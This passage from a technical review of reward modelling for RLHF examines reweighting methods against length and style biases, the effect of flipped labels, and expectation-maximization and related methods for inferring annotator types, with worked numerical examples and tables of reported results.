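But the researchers had to specify the shortcut first. They needed to know that the text without the picture shouldn't be enough to judge a response, though not which patterns in the text were misleading. They note that any other shortcut needs its own restricted model, such as one that receives only the background of an image. For ordinary preference pairs, a developer could build a length model from word counts. Building one for flattery is much harder because the flattery and the substance are in the same sentences.

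The text can also contain good reasons to reject an answer, such as a failure to address the question. The method gives less weight to pairs where such reasons determined the preference, which may explain part of the small loss within datasets.

### Wrong labels in the error set

Suppose there are 10,000 preference pairs, and the longer response is better in 9,000 of them. Annotators mean to choose the better response, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random.

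| Better response | Labels for the longer response | Labels for the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Shorter | 200 | 800 |
| All | 7,400 | 2,600 |

A first model that always picks the longer response gets 2,600 labels wrong. Only 800 of these are true counterexamples, where the shorter response really was better. The other 1,800 are flipped labels.

If the second stage counts each error five times, labels favoring the shorter response have a total weight of 13,000, against 7,400 for the longer one. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature would have given the longer response a bonus of 1.05 points before reweighting. After reweighting, it gives the longer response a penalty of 0.56, so the bias has reversed. Without flipped labels, there would have been 1,000 errors, and counting them five times would have given the shorter response a weight of 5,000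 against 9,000 for the longer one, which would have weakened the bias without reversing it.

The problem would remain even if the reward model could detect both quality and length perfectly. With the original labels, it would give the better response 1.39 points and add nothing for length, because annotators choose the better response 80% of the time whether it is longer or shorter. The model would therefore have no length bias to correct. Upweighting the errors fivefold keeps the 1.39 points for quality but adds a 1.61-point penalty for length. In the 9,000 pairs where the longer response is better, the model would then score it 0.22 points below the worse one.

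More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of flipped labels and $\lambda$ the factor by which the second stage multiplies the errors. Where the longer response is better, labels for it have a total weight proportional to $1-\varepsilon$, and labels against it have a weight proportional to $\lambda\varepsilon$. The ranking reverses when

$$\lambda > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With perfect labels, no factor is large enough to do this. A factor of 50, as in the earlier Waterbirds example, is safe only if fewer than 2% of the labels are wrong.

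Preference labels are much less reliable than that. The next table applies the formula to Abercrombie and colleagues' figure for four language tasks and to the small repeat check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The calculation treats all inconsistency as independent random flips.

| Judgements | Same answer twice | Implied share of flipped labels | Factor that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
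| Four language tasks | about 75% | 15% | 5.8 |
| Preference pairs, strong original preference | 73.9% | 15% | 5.5 |
| All preference pairs in the check | 68% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Preference pairs, slight original preference | 58.6% | 29% | 2.4 |

Disagreement between different annotators is less useful here because it also includes differences in taste.

The limit is also lowest when the two responses are nearly equal, and a first model probably makes many of its errors on these pairs. A developer who used one factor for the whole dataset could therefore reverse the ranking on close pairs, even if the factor was safe on average.

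Error sets for preference data could also be very large. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an ensemble of five small reward models correctly ranked only 66% of the test pairs in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset. If a first model did equally well on its training data, about a third of the pairs would go into the error set. Some would be counterexamples, some mislabeled, and others too difficult for a small model.

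Some developers trust a preference pair less when models disagree with its annotators. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a reward model trained first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. When labels from an ensemble of models contradicted the human annotations, the developers moved the sample to the lower-quality stage. This guards against wrong labels, but if the models share a bias towards longer responses, it also removes counterexamples to that bias from the high-quality stage, which matters most.

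### Separating wrong labels from counterexamples

In the invented example, a flipped label and a true counterexample look identical to the first model, so separating them takes more information.

Additional labels are one way to separate true counterexamples from flipped labels. Suppose a second annotator, who also mislabels 20% of pairs, judges each of the 2,600 errors. This annotator would confirm 640 of the 800 counterexamples and 360 of the 1,800 flipped labels, raising the share of true counterexamples from 31% to 64%. A third annotator with the same error rate would confirm 584 of those 1,000 pairs, and 88% of the 584 would be true counterexamples.

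Some datasets already have enough labels to try this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists an average of 4 labels per pair for MultiPref, 3.5 for HelpSteer2 and 7.6 for a set of Reddit summaries. But two real annotators may also agree on the shorter response because both like short answers, so agreement alone doesn't show that a label is a counterexample for everyone else.

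Another source is a second model that can judge quality. Under the formula Li and colleagues use, a counterexample should have a weight near 1 once the main model has learned the valid feature, because only the shortcut model gets it wrong. If the label is wrong and the shortcut points to the better response, both models have a high loss, so the weight is about one half.

This agrees with their own analysis, which shows that the weight is approximately $1/(2-u)$ when the image resolves a fraction $u$ of the uncertainty left by the text. The weight ranges from one half, when the image resolves none of that uncertainty (as with a random flip), to 1, when it resolves all of it.

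This protection depends on the main model learning the valid feature before it memorizes the wrong labels. Learning from Failure uses the same formula and did badly on Lin and colleagues' noisy coloured digits when colour was the spurious feature. Li and colleagues did not test their method with deliberately flipped labels.

A language model can also judge the annotations. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a factor $\beta$ that varies from pair to pair:

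$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

$D$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $k$ sets how sharply the factor $\beta$ falls as $D$ passes $\theta$. With $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a pair with $D=0.8$ gets a factor of 0.05 and one with $D=0.2$ gets 0.95. A pair with a smaller factor has less influence on the reward model.

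The estimate concerns the chosen response, so an annotator who resists a tempting wrong answer keeps a high weight. This improves on methods that give less weight to every pair likely to provoke a bias, which also lose the informative answers. Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, with labels set so that the biased response usually won three times out of four. They report that models trained with the variable factor preferred biased responses less often than ordinarily trained models.

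Every wrong label in that experiment favoured the biased response. Random flips go in both directions, and in the invented example the harmful ones favour the shorter response. A judge that looked only for length bias would find none in the 2,600 labels for the shorter response, so the 1,800 flipped labels among them would keep their full weight. The judge could detect them only by deciding which response was better, and then the human label would add little.

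The method also needs some labelled data. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge when it pointed in the wrong direction, and chose $k$ and $\theta$ on validation data with known answers.

### Weights from a benchmark

Wang and colleagues take the group information from a benchmark, so they don't have to infer which training pairs are bias-conflicting. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts with responses of known quality, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The better response has the richer style in the Easy split and the plainer style in the Hard split, while the Normal split compares responses in the same style.

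The method, called patterning, gives each training pair a weight according to its effect on these splits:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way. The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs from a public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of the trained model's parameters, favouring versions that still fit the training data.
3. Measure how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on each benchmark split across these versions.
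4. Choose the desired changes in the split losses, and calculate the pair weights that should produce them.
5. Train a new reward model with these weights.

The third step gives the susceptibility of split $s$ to pair $j$:

$$\chi_{sj}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_s,\;\ell_j-L\big]$$

Here $\phi_s$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also tend to do well on the Hard split, the susceptibility is negative, and more weight on the pair should lower the Hard loss. The weights are then

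$$w_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}d)_j$$

where $d$ lists the desired changes, $\alpha$ sets their strength, and $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix, which finds the smallest adjustment that should produce those changes. The main target was $d=(2,-1,-2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, which deliberately makes the Easy split worse. A second target set separate goals for each split in five categories, such as chat and mathematics.

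| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Length only, one run | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

With three targets, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose by 14.2 points, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat prompts but stayed at about 29% on code. RM-Bench served as both target and test, so the gain partly reflects fitting to the benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when they chose the target and strength.

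The last row of the table shows a real case of overcorrection. Wang and colleagues calculated weights from the difference in length alone, on a scale derived from the patterning weights. Within the range they reweighted, weights ran from −1.5, when the preferred response was unusually long for this dataset, to 3.4, when it was unusually short. A negative weight trains the model on the opposite label. The resulting model was more accurate on the Hard split than on the Easy one, so it now favoured plainer responses. Its RewardBench 2 accuracy was 9.4 points below that of a model trained with equal weights in the same run. The researchers note that weaker length weights might have done better.

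Patterning itself also failed to separate length from quality in one group of pairs. With three targets, accuracy on harmless requests that look suspicious fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy split. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and reversed the labels of 27% of them. Setting their weights back to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0%, so many of the reversed labels were probably correct.

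The target with 15 goals avoided most of this damage, with a drop of only 1.7 points on the same requests. It had more detailed group information because it specified what should happen in each category. It also reversed 18.1% of all labels, compared with 5.3% for the simpler target, and did worse on RewardBench 2.

One source of the training data, OffsetBias, provides a check on the weights because it consists of pairs built to counteract style bias. With three targets, these pairs had an average weight of 1.05, only slightly above the overall average and below the 1.07 of the largest source, which had no such purpose. The weights thus reflect measured effects on the benchmark and are a poor guide to finding pairs designed as counterexamples.

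Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. If the weights had identified bias-conflicting pairs from properties of the data alone, we would expect them to transfer better.

Patterning doesn't require group labels on the training pairs, but it does need a benchmark with known answers, and someone had to suspect length and formatting biases before building this one. Better training data can also raise accuracy much more than reweighting does. Wang and colleagues reproduce a Hard accuracy of 86.5% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from a project that curated 26 million preference pairs.

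### Weights from a small trusted dataset

A developer can also learn the weights from a set of trusted preference pairs, without defining any groups. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with equal weights and train a reward model for a while. They then calculate how a small change in each training pair's weight would have affected the loss on the trusted pairs, adjust the weights accordingly, and repeat.

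The main training data were 155,577 pairs from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. On another 6,796 pairs of the same kind, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights. The loss with equal weights must therefore have been about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives every label a probability of 50%. The best method that only selected a subset of the training pairs reached 0.619.

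This approach could separate wrong labels from counterexamples. Training on a flipped label should usually increase the loss on trusted pairs, while training on a true counterexample should reduce it if the trusted pairs include similar cases. Driss and colleagues report that the learned weights reduce the influence of outliers and adversarial examples.

Reweighting methods can also calculate each pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text. This avoids learning a separate weight for every pair and makes it possible to weight new data. But two pairs with similar texts then get similar weights even if only one has a wrong label, so this version is better suited to finding unreliable kinds of pairs than individual mistakes.

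Length also has to be a poor predictor of quality in the trusted pairs. If the longer response is better in 90% of them, as in the invented example, a reward model that favours length will do well on the trusted set, and the learned weights may leave the bias in place.

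## Experiments with simulated annotators whose types are known

Researchers who simulate annotators choose each one's type, so they can hide the types from a method and then compare the groups it finds with the true ones. Most methods tested this way fit a mixture model in which each annotator type has its own reward function, usually with expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with hidden categories.

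### How expectation-maximization sorts annotators

An analyst who knew everyone's type could easily fit a reward function for each type, and one who knew the reward functions could easily sort the annotators. EM starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given the annotator's labels and the current reward functions.
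2. Refit each type's reward function to everyone's labels, weighting each annotator's labels by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. Set each type's share of the population to the average of these probabilities.
3. Repeat until the results stop changing.

Write $\pi_k$ for the share of annotators who belong to type $k$, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ for the probability that type $k$'s reward function gives to choice $j$ of annotator $i$. The probability in the first step is then

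$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_m \pi_m\prod_j P_m(c_{ij})}$$

Suppose two types are equally common, and each of an annotator's observed choices has probability 0.7 under the first type and 0.4 under the second. After one label, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%. After four labels, it is 0.7⁴/(0.7⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 90%.

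Real members of the first type would take longer to sort, because they sometimes make the choice that the second type makes more often. Suppose the first type picks the longer response 70% of the time and the second type 40%. They then pick the shorter response 30% and 60% of the time, so each choice of the shorter response halves the odds in favour of the first type. On average, it takes about 12 labels from a member of the first type to reach odds of nine to one in favour of that type.

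The formula multiplies the probabilities of the choices, so it treats an annotator's labels as independent once the type is known. It also leaves out which prompts the annotator saw. Chidambaram and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that prompts are unrelated to types, so the probabilities of the prompts cancel. The medical experts in the earlier example would violate this assumption.

### Hard and soft assignment

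The version above uses soft assignment, which lets an annotator belong partly to several types. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses hard assignment instead. Each annotator is assigned entirely to the type whose reward function best predicts their labels, and each reward function is refitted only to the labels of the annotators assigned to it. After one label in the example, hard assignment would treat the 64% as 100%.

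Sorting people into types and measuring the differences between types with the same labels exaggerates those differences when each person gives few labels. Suppose nobody cares about length, and each person labels three pairs. If an analyst sorts people by whether they picked the longer response more often, the first group will have picked it on 75% of its pairs and the second group on 25%. With nine labels each, the figures are 64% and 36%. New labels from the same people would split evenly in both groups, so checking the groups against held-out labels would expose the mistake.

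The soft and hard versions become more alike as labels accumulate. In the example with rates of 70% and 40%, the average evidence after 32 labels corresponds to odds of more than 300 to one, so soft assignment is almost the same as hard assignment.

### Two groups with opposing instructions

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated annotators by giving GPT-4 one of two opposing instructions. They used three such pairs of instructions:

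- Prefer a response that an elementary school student could easily understand, or one that only a PhD student in the field could.
- Prefer a concise response, or a very informative one.
- Prefer a friendly and funny response, or an unfriendly one.

Each instruction had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For each pair of instructions, the researchers mixed the 60 training users and fitted two reward models with hard EM. By the fourth round, the algorithm had sorted every user correctly. The researchers report similarly good results for all three pairs.

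The method recovered the groups completely, but under favourable conditions. All 30 users in each group followed the same one-sentence instruction, so they differed only in the pairs they judged and in the randomness of GPT-4's answers. The groups were also the same size, and the researchers supplied the number of groups.

The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups for the reading-level instructions to see how unequal group sizes affect a single reward model. The table shows the model's accuracy for each group.

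| Ratio of the groups | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A ratio of two to one was enough to push accuracy for the smaller group below 50%. This shows why separate reward models could be useful, but not whether EM would find a group that made up one eleventh of the annotators.

The first row also limits how much the two groups could have disagreed. On a pair where they choose differently, a single model is right for one group and wrong for the other. Its average accuracy was 68.6%, so the groups must have agreed on at least 37% of the pairs, assuming both judged the same ones. The algorithm therefore sorted users correctly even though the groups agreed fairly often.

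The final step of MaxMin-RLHF trains one language model to improve the reward of whichever group it serves worst. For the reading-level instructions, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the untuned model's 57.5% of the time when judging for one group and 60.0% for the other. A model trained with a single reward model on groups of equal size scored 56.0% and 52.0%. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a random error of about seven points, so these differences are weak evidence of an improvement. When the groups differed in size, models trained with a single reward model scored between 44% and 48% for the smaller group.

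Chakraborty and colleagues also tested MaxMin-RLHF itself on unequal groups, in a smaller experiment with GPT-2. The larger group, with 80% of the preference data, preferred positive film reviews, and the smaller group preferred short ones. MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and concise, whereas a single reward model led to positive but wordy text. Because this result concerns only the final text, it doesn't show how accurately EM would sort annotators into unequal groups.

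### Opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO uses soft assignment and DPO, so it has no separate reward models. Each type gets its own copy of the language model, and training weights every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

The method was tested on a simulated population designed to be hard to separate. Each user made only one choice, picking whichever of two or three phrases best matched their personality. The phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", came from a set of 990 scored on five personality traits. The first personality (30% of users) favoured openness and extraversion and disliked neuroticism. The second (30%) had exactly the opposite tastes, and the third (40%) favoured conscientiousness and agreeableness.

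Opposite tastes cancel in two-way choices, so the theory predicts that only three-way choices would separate the first two personalities. The table shows the accuracy for each personality. The clustering baseline uses K-means to group users by the text they preferred, then trains one model per cluster.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
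| Clustering, two-way choices | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Clustering, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The results were in the predicted direction. With two-way choices, EM-DPO was hardly better than a single model for the opposed personalities. Three-way choices raised its accuracy for both, but closed only about a quarter of the gap between the single model and models trained with the true types. For the third personality, EM-DPO was less accurate than the single model. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the amount of data, since Chidambaram and colleagues describe the models trained on true types as having a large amount of data as well as correct labels. The identification theorem assumes infinitely many users and doesn't indicate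 how many are enough.

The scoring rule also favours methods that produce several models. For each personality, the researchers used the model with the highest average reward margin (the difference in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses) on that personality's test data, so a mixture gets more attempts than the single model. The rule requires knowing the true types, and it doesn't measure how many users the method assigned correctly. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples, which would give each accuracy a random error of about three points, so the gains of five and seven points for the opposed personalities are suggestive but not very precise.

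### Opinions from four countries

The second test of EM-DPO used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each simulated user belonged to one country and answered 32 questions by drawing from that country's distribution of answers. For example, a simulated Mexican user supported using the army against drug traffickers with probability 84%, opposed it with probability 13%, and otherwise declined to answer. For each question, the simulation then picked another answer at random as the rejected one. The training data had 1,500 users and 48,000 preference pairs.

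| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Clustering | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| True countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than the single model for Britain and Pakistan, and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. On average, it was half a point more accurate. But training on the true countries improved the average by only one point, so the test is a poor measure of whether EM-DPO found the countries, because even perfect recovery would have made little difference.

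For all four countries, EM-DPO had larger reward margins than the models trained on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries. This seems unlikely, because simulated users from the same country all drew their answers from the same distribution, so there were no lasting subgroups to find. A model can also increase its margins by becoming more confident, without ranking more pairs correctly.

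### A hidden vector for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do without a fixed list of types. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), describes each user by a vector of numbers, $z$. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's labelled pairs, $C$, and produces a probability distribution $q(z\mid C)$ over possible vectors. The reward model then scores each response using both the text and the vector. Training maximizes

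$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\big\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is large when the vector helps predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty that keeps the encoder's distribution close to a standard one, $p(z)$, which limits how much detail the vector can hold. A new user needs to label only a few pairs, and the networks need no retraining.

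Poddar and colleagues built two kinds of test data. In the first, two simulated users ranked four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and worst but not on the order of the middle two. In the second, simulated users judged responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response on several qualities. One version had two users, one judging by helpfulness and the other by honesty. Another had four users and used four qualities.

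The table shows accuracy for models based on GPT-2. Distributional preference learning (DPL), an earlier method by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, estimates a range of possible scores for each response without using annotator identifiers.

| Test data | Single reward model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
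| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The baselines look so weak on UltraFeedback partly because the researchers removed all pairs on which every user agreed or had no clear preference. In the two-user version, the users disagreed on every remaining pair, so no single reward model could be right for both. In the pets data, when the researchers kept the pairs on which users agreed, the single model was already right 94.9% of the time.

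Removing these pairs also makes users easier to identify, because with two users every remaining label shows which of them gave it. The encoder's input pairs also came from a small fixed pool, with 100 pairs for the GPT-2 models and 16 for the larger Llama 2. It could have memorized which user made which choice on each pair without learning anything general about honesty or helpfulness. Memorization would also produce the separate clusters that the vectors formed for the two users. However, VPL applied the inferred vector to other pairs, and its accuracy on them shows that the vector was useful for prediction.

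The researchers also simulated inconsistent users by flipping some of the labels that the encoder received at test time. VPL still outperformed the baselines with 25% of the labels flipped, and it did better when the encoder received more labels. We would expect more labels to help when two users disagree on every pair. If each label points to the right user 75% of the time, the majority of three labels does so 84% of the time, and the majority of seven does so 93% of the time. When half the labels were flipped, VPL did no better than a single reward model because the labels contained no information about the user.

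VPL can select the pairs whose answers should reveal most about $z$. In simulated control tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. This selection could be especially useful with real annotators, because they agree on many pairs. But Poddar and colleagues tested VPL only on simulated users, because realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale.

### Clustering users while learning their rewards

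*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, an EM method for users of robots. The users label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad, so the data contain no preference pairs, but the probability of belonging to each cluster has the same form as before.

PREC first trains an encoder to predict how the robot's state will change next. This step uses only the movements, so mistakes in the labels can't affect it. PREC then freezes the encoder and uses EM to fit a small reward model for each cluster of users.

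The assignment is a compromise between hard and soft. If $\hat z_i$ is the most probable cluster for user $i$, the user's labels have the weight

$$\omega_{ik}=\max\big(\mathbf 1[\hat z_i=k],\,\nu\big)$$

in cluster $k$, where the first term in the brackets is 1 for the user's own cluster and 0 for the others. With $\nu=0.05$, the labels count fully in the user's own cluster and 5% in every other one. This "leak" prevents a reward model from overfitting when its cluster has only a few members. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the assumed cluster shares stay fixed, no round of the algorithm can lower the quantity it maximizes. The proof guarantees that this quantity settles down, but not that the clusters are correct.

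They tested recovery with 30 scripted users, each with their own weights for three qualities of movement, including stability and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 clips, marking a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The researchers then used the silhouette score to measure how well the clusters separated users with different true weights. This score ranges from −1 to 1 and compares each user's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. The table shows averages over four simulated robots.

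| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| K-means on the clips each user liked and disliked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Estimate each user's weights, then K-means | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Unlike PREC, the method in the third row was given the three true qualities. It still did much worse than PREC with five clusters, probably because it had to estimate each user's weights from 50 labels before grouping users. PREC combines the labels of similar users while it is still learning the clusters. This result is good evidence for learning clusters and rewards together when each person supplies few labels.

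Kim and colleagues also trained robots on the learned rewards. With three or five clusters, PREC generally served users better than one pooled reward model or a separate model for each user. This mostly held when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels. PREC also did better than VPL, which they think had too few labels to infer each user's vector reliably. But they had adapted VPL from pairs of texts to single clips, so the comparison may not apply to language models. They leave tests with real people to future work.

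### Methods without annotator identifiers

Apart from the personality test, all of these experiments gave the method several labels from each user and showed which labels came from the same user. A few methods try to represent disagreement without this information.

In the simplest test case, two users have different preferences. *A Density Estimation Perspective on Learning from Pairwise Human Preferences* (Dumoulin and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic examples of this case to show how learning one reward function fails. Poddar and colleagues built a similar example with four simulated annotators, whose reward functions had peaks in different places. A single reward model averaged the peaks. DPL captured the uncertainty in the scores but could not recover the separate peaks. VPL recovered them, but it had the advantage of receiving several labels from the same annotator.

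DPL's estimates can still be useful as a warning, because a wide range of scores for a response suggests that people disagree about it or that some other hidden factor affects the labels. The range doesn't show which users would like the response, so DPL was no better than a single model on the two-user UltraFeedback data.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* sets a different goal. It looks for a collection of reward functions whose votes reproduce the split among annotators on every pair. If reward function $r_k$ has weight $w_k$ in the collection, the condition is

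$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1\big[r_k(x,y_1)>r_k(x,y_2)\big]=P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

If 70% of annotators prefer the first response, the reward functions that score it higher should together have 70% of the total weight. The method needs an estimate of how annotators split on a pair, but not their identities.

A collection of reward functions can meet this condition without matching any annotator types. In the earlier population, everyone has the same mild leaning and picks the longer response 77% of the time. Reward functions with 23% of the weight would then prefer the shorter response, although no annotator has a lasting preference for it. If annotators split evenly on every pair, any two exactly opposed reward functions with equal weight would meet the condition. Calibration is a reasonable goal for a developer who wants a range of answers that reflects how people vote, but it is too weak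 to establish who holds which values.

### How the starting point affects the result

Chidambaram and colleagues note that EM is sensitive to its starting point and can stop at a poor solution. Their implementation starts from K-means clusters. They suggest that annotators' demographics or a language model's initial estimates might work better.

When the data don't identify the types, the starting point can completely determine the result. Suppose nobody cares about length and each annotator labels one pair. An analyst starts EM with the guess that half of the annotators favour the longer response by two points and half favour the shorter one by the same amount. EM then assigns an annotator to the first type with probability 88% if they picked the longer response and 12% if they picked the shorter one. After weighting, 88% of the first type's labels favour the longer response, so refitting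 that type's reward function gives the same two-point bonus for length.

EM has therefore converged after one round on two types that don't exist. It would also have kept a starting guess of one point or three points. Hard assignment would do worse, because it would put everyone who picked the longer response in one group and estimate that this group always prefers long answers.

With two labels per annotator, the false types gradually disappear. The rate at which the first type picks the longer response falls from 88% to 74% in the first round, then to 70%, 67%, 65% and 64%, and eventually converges to 50%. Even with unlimited annotators, an analyst who stopped after five rounds would report a clear difference between two types.

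Running EM from many starting points helps to detect this problem. If different runs fit the data equally well but produce different types, the data can't distinguish between those sets of types. Agreement between runs is less conclusive, because the runs may share a wrong assumption, such as the wrong model of random errors.

### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never worsens the best fit to the training data, because the new type can duplicate an existing one. An analyst therefore needs another way to choose the number of types, such as checking how well each model predicts labels left out of training.

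Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types using validation data from each known group. Accuracy showed no clear trend, but the reward margins either peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that. They used four types in both experiments, which matched the four countries but not the three personalities. Their procedure therefore did not recover the true number in the test where they had specified the types most precisely.

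The extra type also complicates a later result. The paper combines the models for the different types into a single model that keeps the largest shortfall of any group small. On the personality data, this reduced the largest shortfall from 4.14 with an ordinary single model to 3.44. But the paper lists shortfalls for four groups, so these groups are apparently the inferred types. A small shortfall for every inferred type doesn't guarantee a small one for each of the three personalities.

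The other methods avoid the question of how many types there are. Chakraborty and colleagues specified two groups because they had created two. VPL does not use a fixed number of types, although someone still has to decide how to interpret its vectors. In PREC, the deployer chooses the number of clusters based on how many robot policies it can validate, so the number is not an estimate of how many kinds of people there are.

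PREC's results also show that a clustering score may be weak evidence of how many groups exist. The silhouette score was highest with two clusters, while the Calinski-Harabasz index, another measure of how well clusters are separated, was highest with three. Both scores used the users' true weights, which would not be available for real people.

If tastes vary continuously, there is no correct number of types. As the dataset grew, finer distinctions would become detectable, and a test on held-out labels would tend to favour more types. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret.

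### From planted types to people

Success on simulated annotators with known types shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold. It is much weaker evidence about how the method will do on real annotators, because the simulation usually makes those assumptions true. In the tests of MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO, every annotator belonged to exactly one of a few types, and members of a type shared the same reward function, instruction or distribution of answers.

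The number of labels needed also depends on how often the types disagree. In the example with rates of 70% and 40%, about 12 labels were needed on average to reach odds of nine to one. If the types differed on only one pair in ten, it would take about 120. Simulations that remove the pairs on which everyone agrees leave out this difficulty. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, annotators' preferences diverged on only a minority of pairs, and some of that disagreement was probably random.

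Real annotators may also fall between the types. Someone who picks the longer response 55% of the time is halfway between the two types in the example. After 100 labels, EM would assign this person to one type or the other with at least 90% confidence in about 69% of cases. The formula compares only the types in the model, so a high probability means that one type fits better than the other, even if neither fits well. If most annotators had probabilities near 0 or 1, an analyst could easily mistake this for evidence of two distinct groups.

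A more demanding simulation would include populations with no types, or with tastes that vary continuously, and count how often a method reported separate groups. Poddar and colleagues ran a related check by training VPL on language data with a single shared preference, where it was as accurate as an ordinary reward model. This suggests that the hidden vector didn't make predictions less accurate when users agreed, but accuracy alone can't show whether the encoder still sorted those users into groups.

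## Studies that group real annotators by their labels

Researchers can't look up the true types of real annotators, so they usually check whether treating annotators differently improves predictions of held-out choices. This check requires annotators whose tastes differ, and in some of the most impressive tests the researchers created those differences themselves.

### Blends of prototype tastes

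Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of a few prototype tastes. In one version of their method, each prototype is an ideal response, represented as a point $p_k$, and the ideal point of user $i$ is a weighted average of the prototypes:

$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}=1$$

The user tends to prefer whichever response is closer to this point. A neural network shared by all users defines the distance, which is meant to reflect how different two responses seem to people. Suppose one prototype is a 50-word answer, the other is a 250-word answer, and distance is the difference in length. A user with three quarters of the weight on the first prototype has an ideal length of 100 words, and would choose an 80-word answer over a 200-word one. In another version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the same user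 can want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another.

A PAL weight of 0.25 describes an annotator's taste, whereas a probability in EM expresses uncertainty about the annotator's type. PAL can therefore represent people who fall between two types, but not people outside the range of the prototypes, such as someone who wants 400 words in this example.

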